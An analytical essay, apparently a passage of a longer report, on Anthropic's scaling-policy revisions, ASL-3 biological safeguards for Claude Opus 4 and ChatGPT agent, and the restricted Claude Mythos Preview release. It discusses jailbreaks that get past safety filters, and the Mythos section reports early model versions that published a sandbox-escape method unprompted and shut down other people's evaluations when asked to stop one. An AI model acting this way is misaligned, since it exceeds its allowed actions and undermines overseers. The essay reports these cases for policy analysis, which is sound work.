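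Under these rules, Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk from AI was high and release the model anyway. If the decision relied heavily on the argument that competitors were just as dangerous, the board and the Trust would have to approve the report. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm people as much as a pause would. METR's president, Chris Painter, worried that without a threshold that halts development, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that alarms people.

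#### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused, careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether this is right depends on how other developers would respond to a pause.

Suppose three developers each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 6. If one pauses and the others carry on unchanged, the total falls to 4. But if the others had been relying on its research and following its example, each might add 3.5 points without it, which raises the total to 7. The pause reduces the risk only if the other two together add less than 6 points.

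Nobody knows the real figures. Williams and Freund think a pause could also have lowered the others' share by convincing them or their governments that the danger was real. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected that in the political climate of 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

### What the policy made Anthropic do

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. His assessment of the policy was longer and more candid than the company's. He is hardly neutral, since he was defending a change he had championed and is married to one of Anthropic's founders. But several of his admissions are unflattering to Anthropic, which makes them easier to believe.

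Karnofsky's first goal for scaling policies had been to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and he thought the weapons filters showed that this could succeed. Engineers had to build the filters into every product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose innocent questions had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partners selling Claude used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and some had their own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy, although he was unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

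Anthropic's scaling policy is some of the best evidence that dangerous capability testing added friction to frontier AI releases. The policy was a burden across the company, and someone who saw the work from inside thinks the safeguards would have been weaker without it.

The results for security were mixed. Anthropic hired and built more, but its staff disagreed about what the company had promised. Some thought even a skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal a model, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. The company put a lot of work into limiting how quickly data could leave its network, and he worried that it had neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

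Preparation for the next level went badly. The safeguards seemed so far out of reach that the earlier urgency disappeared. Karnofsky also said he had felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the abilities in question, since admitting they had them could have forced Anthropic to stop. He did not think the company had actually made an unreasonable judgment.

That finding is a problem for anyone who wants companies to make strict promises and run their own tests, because a company has more reason to avoid finding a bad result when the consequences would be more serious. Anthropic dealt with this by reducing the consequences. It could instead have given the decision to somebody else, but Williams and Freund note that under version 3.0 Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

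### Whether it influenced law

Karnofsky's second goal was to try out practices that governments could later require. He thought this had partly worked, because much of the promising regulation that had passed or nearly passed amounted to requiring companies to have something like a scaling policy. But he did not think any government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under specified conditions.

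One reader objected that under the European Union's code of practice, companies are already supposed to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The reader assumed that companies would judge acceptability by the methods in their own scaling policies. If so, a company that weakens its policy may also weaken its legal duty.

His third goal was broader agreement about the risks, and he saw some progress on it. Companies had admitted to greater risks as their models' scores rose, and Anthropic had published more of its reasoning. But he now thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross late enough for the evidence to convince governments but early enough to prevent serious danger.

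So Christiano was right that voluntary policies would give lawmakers something to copy, but lawmakers mostly copied the duty to write and publish a policy. Hubinger's theory of change also needed governments to enforce the stopping points. In the discussion after the rewrite, he accepted that people should now put less weight on that theory, as Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Hubinger's reason was that the theory had always depended on regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. He saw version 3.0 as a switch to a different theory, based on transparency.

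It is harder to tell whether the policy also made stronger laws less likely. Scaling policies appeared when, in Karnofsky's own view, the prospects for strict regulation were close to their peak. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments at that time to make the case for a voluntary approach. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had intended and expected the opposite, since showing that such commitments worked would make them easier to turn into law.

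Thomas may well be right about the intention, but even a sincere concession can prevent a law. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and money had gone into tests and conditional commitments. He thought more of it should have gone into persuading governments to slow AI down directly, such as by limiting the computing power used in training. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political interest in such limits.

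The two men disagree about what a campaign would have achieved, and neither can prove his view. Nobody in the discussion named a bill that failed because legislators trusted Anthropic's policy. The critic predicted that companies would persuade governments to accept a weak version, which has partly come true, but the weak version may have been the only one available.

### Who relied on the promise

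Mowshowitz mainly complained that people had acted on a promise Anthropic did not keep. In 2023, a critic said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. This is a fair reading of the policy's amendment rules, but few people would call something a commitment if the company could drop it whenever keeping it seemed unwise. Thomas conceded that Anthropic's text and many employees' statements, including some of his own, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment and agreed that the policy had played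 some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

Thomas also said that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published the version in which it still called the policy a public commitment. The early discussion does not show that Anthropic had already decided on the change, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved it only "very recently". Still, for about a year outsiders valued a promise that some insiders were already trying to replace.

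In the terms of Maxwell and colleagues' model, the public overestimated the concession's value. The concession still had some value, because the weapons filters were real and remained in place.

Hardly any of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should still answer for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had a model waiting for release. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to hold a similar view. They preferred an honest policy to a commitment Anthropic would not have kept, but feared that other companies would weaken their policies without publishing more in return.

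### Two readings of the revision

Anthropic dropped the commitment either because keeping it was about to become burdensome or because no government or competitor had matched it. Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could manage and dropped its promise to adopt those that were too burdensome, but the latter were also the ones that required help from governments or restraint from competitors.

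The timing favors the reassurance account. Under the old policy, a model crossed a threshold if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

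But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier. Crossing the threshold would also have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, not to pause, and it was already publishing reports on that risk. The thresholds that might have forced a pause were further away, though Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Anthropic therefore gave up the commitment before it could have forced a pause, but after seeing roughly what keeping it would involve.

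The second reading fits poorly with the facts of early 2026. Competitors had copied the form of the policy, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, "has not yet arisen". Version 2.0 already had an exception for cases where competitors were reckless. To use it, Anthropic would have had to admit that its own models were part of a serious danger and lobby for regulation. Karnofsky thought using the exception would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other companies to drop inconvenient commitments. Version 3.0 moved similar duties into future Risk Reports, where they apply only if Anthropic thinks the risk across the industry is high and uses its competitors' behavior to justify continuing.

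Karnofsky also contradicts the second reading in part. He wrote that the lack of regulation was not new in 2026 and that his main reason for the rewrite was to correct flaws in the design. He thought committing to pause unilaterally had never been a good idea. If the lack of matching rules was the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been campaigning hard for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required, although they acknowledged that the politics were difficult.

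The first reading is closer to the truth, but the second explains why Anthropic had so much to lose by pausing. It would have lost much less if the law had made every developer pause together. Without such a law, Anthropic was not willing to pause alone, as the reader who worried about competitive pressure had predicted in 2023.

Anthropic continued to show restraint after the commitment ended. In April 2026 it clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it judged under version 3.0, from general release. By September it had reported slowing some of its training to improve safety. But the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still states that Anthropic cannot commit to unilaterally following its recommendations for the industry. Mowshowitz has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever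 makes a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

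## Biological-risk thresholds in 2025: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic first used the safeguards for its third safety level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. OpenAI took a similar step when it released ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had established that its model was dangerous, but each added safeguards because it could not show that the model was safe without them.

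### What Anthropic tested

Under Anthropic's policy, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic itself tested only for biological risks. It relied on government institutes for chemical risks and on a US nuclear agency for radiological and nuclear risks.

Testers examined versions of Opus 4 from several points in training, including some that would not refuse dangerous requests. To be cautious, they included the scores of all these versions in the report to the company's decision-makers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the main biology results for Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day.

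| Test | Limits set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in people's written weapons plans | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out the threshold; above 80% suggests the model has crossed it | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
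| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The first test was an uplift study in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People without Claude scored 25% on average and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, but every participant made at least one critical error.

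Opus 4 was therefore below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was sensible with such small groups. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the ratio could be as low as 50 ÷ 38 (about 1.3) or as high as 76 ÷ 12 (about 6.3), although both averages are unlikely to be that far off at once.

The upper limit of 5 was less sensible. When people without the model score 25%, even perfect plans from everyone with it give a ratio of only 4. The trial could therefore cast doubt on the model's safety but could hardly have shown by this measure that the model was dangerous.

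The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 also did slightly worse than an earlier Claude model on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered that test unreliable because people had to grade the answers by hand.

Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but its policy left it little choice, because it had promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. This rule puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, as the ControlAI adviser wanted, but Anthropic also judges whether it has met that burden.

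Anthropic was more lenient with Sonnet 4. It released the model with the ordinary safeguards even though the model's virology scores were in the range where Anthropic's method called for additional evaluation, and the model beat the experts on the image questions. Anthropic had some grounds for this, since Deloitte found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4. But Anthropic's planning trial had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

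Anthropic built the safeguards mainly because of its policy and earlier tests, not because of the May results. It had published plans for them in October 2024. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it decided to use them on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). A May result showing less risk would probably have changed little at launch, although Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards later if it found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

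### What ASL-3 added

The main addition was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers as they appear, and can stop an answer partway through. To train them, Anthropic described which uses were forbidden, borderline or harmless, and had a model generate examples of each. At launch the filters covered only biological weapons.

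Anthropic's models already refused dangerous requests, but people could get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. It assumed that an amateur would need weeks or months of advice to make a weapon, so one leaked answer would matter less than a jailbreak that kept working. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concedes that this assumption might be wrong, because someone could get a useful plan in a short session and carry it out without further help.

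Anthropic had tested earlier filters by inviting the public to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got through all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. This result is less reassuring for Opus 4 because its filters were smaller models than those in the challenge. But in a separate automated test, the Opus 4 filters blocked 98.3% of attacks that had worked on an early version of the system, compared with 93.1% for filters that had withstood thousands of hours of expert attacks.

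Anthropic nevertheless expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on up to one day in five to ten. The filters made misuse harder and slower, which is all Anthropic claimed. It also offered up to $26,000 to people who reported jailbreaks, and paid other companies to look for them on black markets.

ASL-3 also required better protection of the model's files against theft. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Two people had to approve access to the files, and company computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. At a hypothetical limit of one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need nearly six weeks to copy 1,000 gigabytes, giving Anthropic time to notice.

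### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. It could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's policy still counted a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known threat, and required safeguards to be in place before such a model was released.

OpenAI had warned in June that it expected its coming models to reach the High level for biological risk. Its system card for ChatGPT agent said the company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High as a precaution. Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way about Claude Opus 4. Both companies deserve credit for acting before they had proof, because such proof takes months to collect.

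OpenAI monitored conversations in two stages. A fast filter picked out those about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the content was dangerous and should be blocked. OpenAI could also ban users who kept trying to get dangerous content. It offered ChatGPT agent to paying customers on launch day, and in August it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification.

So one classification affected more than one launch. Similarly, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in the 2026 version of its policy, but promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards.

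### What the safeguards cost

The filters cost money because Anthropic has to run additional models alongside Claude, and they also block some harmless questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the filters, measured both drawbacks for an early version. Anthropic published figures for a much cheaper design in January 2026.

| | Early version, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | New design, January 2026 |
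|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | "Moderate" | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the filters | 0.38% | No overall figure | 0.05% |

In 2025 the filters wrongly blocked about one harmless request in 260, but by 2026 that had fallen to one in 2,000. Adding 23.7% to the cost of answering questions would be a serious expense for a company with millions of users, while adding 1% is easy to absorb. The early figures therefore overstate the current burden of the filters.

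These averages understate the burden on biologists, because most people never ask Claude about viruses. When Anthropic tried training its filters on newly discovered jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless questions blocked in a graduate-level biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Organizations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, but Anthropic vets them by hand, and a large laboratory can probably get through that process more easily than a student can.

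Anthropic devoted substantial staff to security. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5% minimum it had expected ASL-3 to require. Some of them would have held those jobs anyway, because any company with valuable secrets needs security staff.

Neither company reported that these safeguards had delayed its launch. The clearest delay that summer involved a different OpenAI model, whose weights the company planned to let anyone download. On July 11, Sam Altman postponed its release for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, concluded that even these did not reach the High threshold, and released the model on August 5, about three weeks late.

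That episode fits the friction account well, although Altman's announcement is the only evidence of the reason for the delay. It also suggests why the other launches were on time. OpenAI can filter the use of a model on its own servers and improve the filter later, but it cannot do this once people have downloaded the model, so it had to settle the safety question before release.

### The policy edit of May 14

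Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic weakened ASL-3, the security standard it was about to apply. ASL-3 had previously required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version no longer required protection against any "sophisticated" insider or any insider compromised by a state.

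Anthropic's definition of "sophisticated" made the change larger than it sounds. It covered anyone who had standing access to systems that process the model's files or could request temporary access, so an employee with no particular skill could count as sophisticated. Anthropic did not say how many employees this included.

Anthropic called the revision minor and gave its reasons in a public change log. It argued that the main danger for weapons was large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the models.

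ASL-3 still promised to stop criminals, but a critic replied that criminals often break into companies by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not protected against its own staff may not be protected against criminals either. The critic also suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule because it could not meet the old one. The critic acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.

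Someone else defended the timing, arguing that companies understand a risk better as it gets closer and may then reasonably decide that a lower standard is enough. But outsiders can influence a policy only if they have time to object, and here they had about a week. Anthropic's reason is fairly convincing for biological weapons. It would have been more convincing in March, because a company that relaxes a rule just before the rule applies looks as if it is fitting the rule to what it has managed to do.

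A related complaint was that Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards after dropping its promise to define that level in advance. In response, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

The May edit gives the reassurance account real but limited support. Anthropic loosened a safeguard as a model approached the threshold, but it didn't raise the threshold to let Opus 4 pass, and it kept the filters.

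### Whether the finding made release easier to defend

No law would have stopped Anthropic from releasing Opus 4 untested, and doing so might have drawn less criticism at first. Anthropic instead told the public that it couldn't rule out a serious danger, and published long documents in which critics found faults.

The finding probably helped more with people who would not read those documents. A business customer or a minister could hear that the model might be dangerous, and that the company had a standard for such models and had met it. This sounds like regulatory compliance, even though Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own performance.

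Much depended on how Anthropic interpreted the policy's requirement that safeguards be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to a weapon, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It argued, correctly, that nobody could yet reliably quantify the risk. But someone who heard only that Opus 4 met ASL-3 would probably not guess that this interpretation allowed for a universal jailbreak to be available on one day in ten.

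The label made the release easier to defend, and this was partly deserved because Anthropic had built something that worked. The evidence of reassurance is limited to the release, since nobody has shown that either launch persuaded a legislator to drop a bill.

### Whether the tests measured real danger

Most of the tests measured what people or models could write, but building a weapon also requires laboratory work. Anthropic acknowledged this and called its planning trial a much weaker proxy than a real-world attempt.

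*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the laboratory trial that Musheno describes, which tested whether AI helps novices with practical work. The researchers randomly assigned the 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants attempted five tasks that together served as a proxy for the kind of work that worries biosecurity experts. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the core set of tasks.

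Hardly anyone did, either with AI (four of 77 people, or 5.2%) or without it (five of 76, or 6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. In the planning trial, by contrast, people with Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as people without it, so a written plan is evidently a poor guide to whether a beginner can carry it out.

However, AI may still have helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

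The main measure was also too insensitive to detect a moderate effect. Even if ten people with AI had finished instead of four, compared with five in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The participants were also not much like the most worrying attackers, who might have some laboratory experience, more time and a stronger motive. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the models have improved greatly since then.

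The trial makes it seem less likely that, without the new safeguards, Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent would have enabled many amateurs to make weapons. It doesn't show that the companies were wrong to add the safeguards, because they had to decide in May and July, before the results came out the following February.

### Would the safeguards exist without thresholds?

Companies have other reasons to filter dangerous answers. A biological attack planned with a chatbot would be a disaster for the company that sold the chatbot, which might be sued. OpenAI added a monitor for biological requests to its o3 model in April 2025, three months before it classified anything as High. But it already had a policy by then and knew that its models were approaching the threshold.

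xAI is a better comparison because its policy was still a draft when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Its August model card describes filters on requests about biological and chemical weapons, so a developer could add such filters with no threshold in force. But xAI published this more than a month after the launch, and by then it could copy what Anthropic and OpenAI had done. DeepSeek went further in the other direction, releasing the files of its R1 model that January. Filters on DeepSeek's own servers could not restrain anyone who had downloaded them.

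A developer with a threshold can also decide that a model is below it. The critic of Anthropic's May edit thought that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed Anthropic's threshold, and that both had much weaker safeguards. If so, the safeguards depended more on whether a developer admitted that its model might be dangerous than on how dangerous the model was.

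Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 make the best comparison because Anthropic released them on the same day, with the same competitors and the same reputation to protect. Anthropic had working filters but put them only on Opus 4. Opus 4 was more capable, so Anthropic might have made the same choice without a formal threshold. But Sonnet 4 had also beaten expert virologists on one test, and a company filtering its models mainly to avoid bad publicity would have had good reason to filter both.

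Without thresholds, most leading developers would probably still have blocked the most obviously dangerous requests by late 2025. It seems much less likely that Anthropic would have accepted the computing costs, the complaints from biologists and more than 100 new security controls for a danger it could not show was real.

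## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back in 2026

By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. This was much stronger evidence of a dangerous capability than Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4, which it never showed could help an amateur make a weapon. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, although its scaling policy did not require this.

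### From internal use to the announcement

Anthropic could tell during training that the model would be unusually capable. It had previously let staff use a new model as soon as the tests during training looked satisfactory. This time, according to the model's system card, it first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version widely on February 24.

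On the same day, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy. The new version dropped the commitment to pause, and Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for doing this before a model was waiting for release. That praise now looks a little generous, although Mythos Preview was unfinished and the rewrite had been under way for a year.

The 24-hour review missed a lot. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents involving the model inside the company. During one test, the model followed an instruction to break out of an isolated computer and contact a researcher, but then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for everyone. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these early versions were when it gave them to staff, partly because its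 automated tests did not resemble long sessions on networked computers. It changed the training and did not see such severe misbehavior in the final version.

The hacking results were more dramatic, though this varied by test. Mythos Preview solved every puzzle Anthropic gave it from a standard set, so that test could no longer measure its limits. On a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, the models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack. The LessWrong essay *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* reports that Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.9%.

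Mythos Preview therefore looks about 1.2 times as good as its predecessor on one test and 80 times as good on the other. The Firefox test probably exaggerates the danger, because Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defenses and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, since fixed in newer versions. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete outside testers' simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert more than ten hours. But that network was poorly defended, and the model failed against a simulated industrial system.

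The most persuasive evidence came from real software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing let defenders use the model first. Its launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests but did not block risky ones, because people who repair software often need to ask the same questions as people who attack it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and said it would not offer similarly capable models to the public until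 it had better safeguards.

### The footnote

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision to hold the model back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed the dangers the policy covers, including chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of research, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. The model passed this formal risk assessment even though Anthropic considered it too dangerous to sell to the public, because hacking was not a major category in the policy.

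The footnote can be read as good news about testing. Anthropic got an alarming result before launching the model, cited it, and restricted access although no law or policy required this. This is close to the strongest possible evidence for the friction account. It also counts against the ControlAI adviser's view that tests are useful only where a law forbids dangerous releases, though not against the adviser's narrower claim about external evaluators.

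The episode can also be read as bad news about scaling policies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was six weeks old when Anthropic found the most obviously dangerous ability it had yet seen in a model, and the policy did not cover it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, found this alarming, especially since Anthropic had known about the model when it published the policy. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* goes further, arguing that version 3.0 could not have blocked the release because Anthropic had designed it not to block releases.

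One commenter on that essay interpreted Anthropic more charitably, as only distinguishing a specific threat from the broader dangers the policy was about. This fits the policy's definition of catastrophe, which covers the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. But the definition Anthropic uses to comply with regulations includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, which a bad cyberattack could easily do.

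The damage might even have counted as a catastrophe under the policy's 2023 version, which set the level at hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, so a freely available model that increased that by 40% would add $200 billion in a year. Nobody knows whether Mythos Preview would have done so, but the possibility seems serious enough for a policy on catastrophic risk to cover.

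Both readings are right, but they matter to different people. Someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic should be somewhat reassured that it held the model back. Mowshowitz was, and argued that a company with good sense would act even if its policy didn't require it to, and that no policy would save us from a company without good sense. But anyone deciding whether to rely on scaling policies should be worried, because even a law requiring companies to follow their published policies would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model.

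Anthropic may not have fully followed the policy's reporting rules either. Version 3.0 requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published the discussion for Mythos Preview on April 7. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, another LessWrong post, argues that some partners had received the model well before then, and Anthropic's announcement mentions partners who had used it for several weeks. The dispute is whether giving a model to a few companies counts as releasing it, a question that matters more as companies restrict more models.

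### What rested on judgment

Anthropic conceded in the system card that its assessments of model capabilities "increasingly rely on subjective judgments". Mythos Preview scored close to full marks on many of the objectively scored tests, so those tests could no longer do much to rule out dangerous capabilities. The company had to rely more on trends in its models' performance and on what its staff thought of the model. It called the trends noisy and the staff reports not necessarily reliable.

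Anthropic's threshold for AI research was a model that could double the pace of progress. Its own index of model ability had recently been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the two periods. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to discoveries by its human researchers but would not publish the details.

Staff who answered a survey thought the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that this would speed up progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* checks this with a simple formula. If productivity quadruples, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^e, where e measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output.

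| Value of e | How much faster progress becomes |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4^0.3 ≈ 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 4^0.5 = 2 times |
| 0.6 | 4^0.6 ≈ 2.3 times |

Anthropic's conclusion therefore requires e to be below 0.5. The essay cites one paper that estimates e at 0.2 to 0.5 and another that estimates it at 0.4 to 0.7. Anthropic could be right, but neither the published estimates nor a survey of how productive people feel can settle the matter. The company said it held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

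Anthropic restricted the model based on its most concrete evidence, which concerned software flaws, and ruled out another serious danger based partly on its own staff's impressions. An outsider can check whether a software flaw exists much more easily than whether those impressions are right.

### Other reasons to hold the model back

Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to offer the model to everyone. In a draft blog post that it accidentally made public, quoted by The Information, Anthropic called Mythos very expensive to run and said it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". Demand already exceeded the company's server capacity. The draft is good evidence because Anthropic did not write it to answer critics, and it suggests that the public would have had to wait for Mythos even if the model had been poor at hacking.

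*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that by May more people doubted Anthropic's claim that its motive was purely safety. The draft does make "purely" hard to believe. However, a shortage of computers doesn't explain why Anthropic allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity, or why in June it released the same underlying model in two versions at the same price and restricted access only to the one with fewer safeguards.

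The $100 million in free use was only about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized sales of $19 billion, so it is weak evidence about the company's server capacity.

Publicity is another possible motive. *Release tension* (2026), a magazine article from that April, calls exclusivity a powerful marketing tool. It describes the board of an Asian bank summoning its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) notes the "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" that came with the announcement. Lee reports that some outside analysis found the model less fearsome than Anthropic had suggested.

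But Anthropic would have attracted this attention whether or not it was sincere, so the attention is weak evidence of its motive. Mowshowitz argued that a bluff would have failed quickly, because the partners included the world's largest technology and security companies, which could test the model themselves. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not a partner, found the risks credible and thought extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

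The restriction also had commercial advantages. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* describes Project Glasswing as a substantial commercial release to about 50 organizations, which would pay high prices once their free use ran out. But Anthropic was giving up sales to all its other customers, an odd way to maximize revenue unless it had too few computers to serve them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes a less ordinary advantage, that a private, barely regulated company now had the means to break into almost any well-known software. There is no evidence that Anthropic used this power for its own benefit.

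Limited capacity probably explains part of the wait, and the hacking results explain who got access and what they could do with it. The publicity was welcome, but nobody has produced evidence that it led to the decision to hold the model back.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that releasing such abilities to the public would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

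A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model, according to their joint system card. When a Fable user makes a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Vetted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of these safeguards lifted. Fable 5 also redirects some requests that could help a competitor train its own model on Claude's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That safeguard presumably protects Anthropic's business at least as much as the public.

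Anthropic executive Dianne Na Penn told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. Investors would presumably want the company's best model on sale.

Anthropic wrote that nobody had adequate safeguards even though its own staff and outsiders had been testing Fable's for weeks. The most charitable explanation is that Anthropic still lacked safeguards precise enough to separate defenders from attackers, and settled for filters that would block some of both. Penn admitted that the filters would stop some harmless requests at first. But at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so most customers gave up little.

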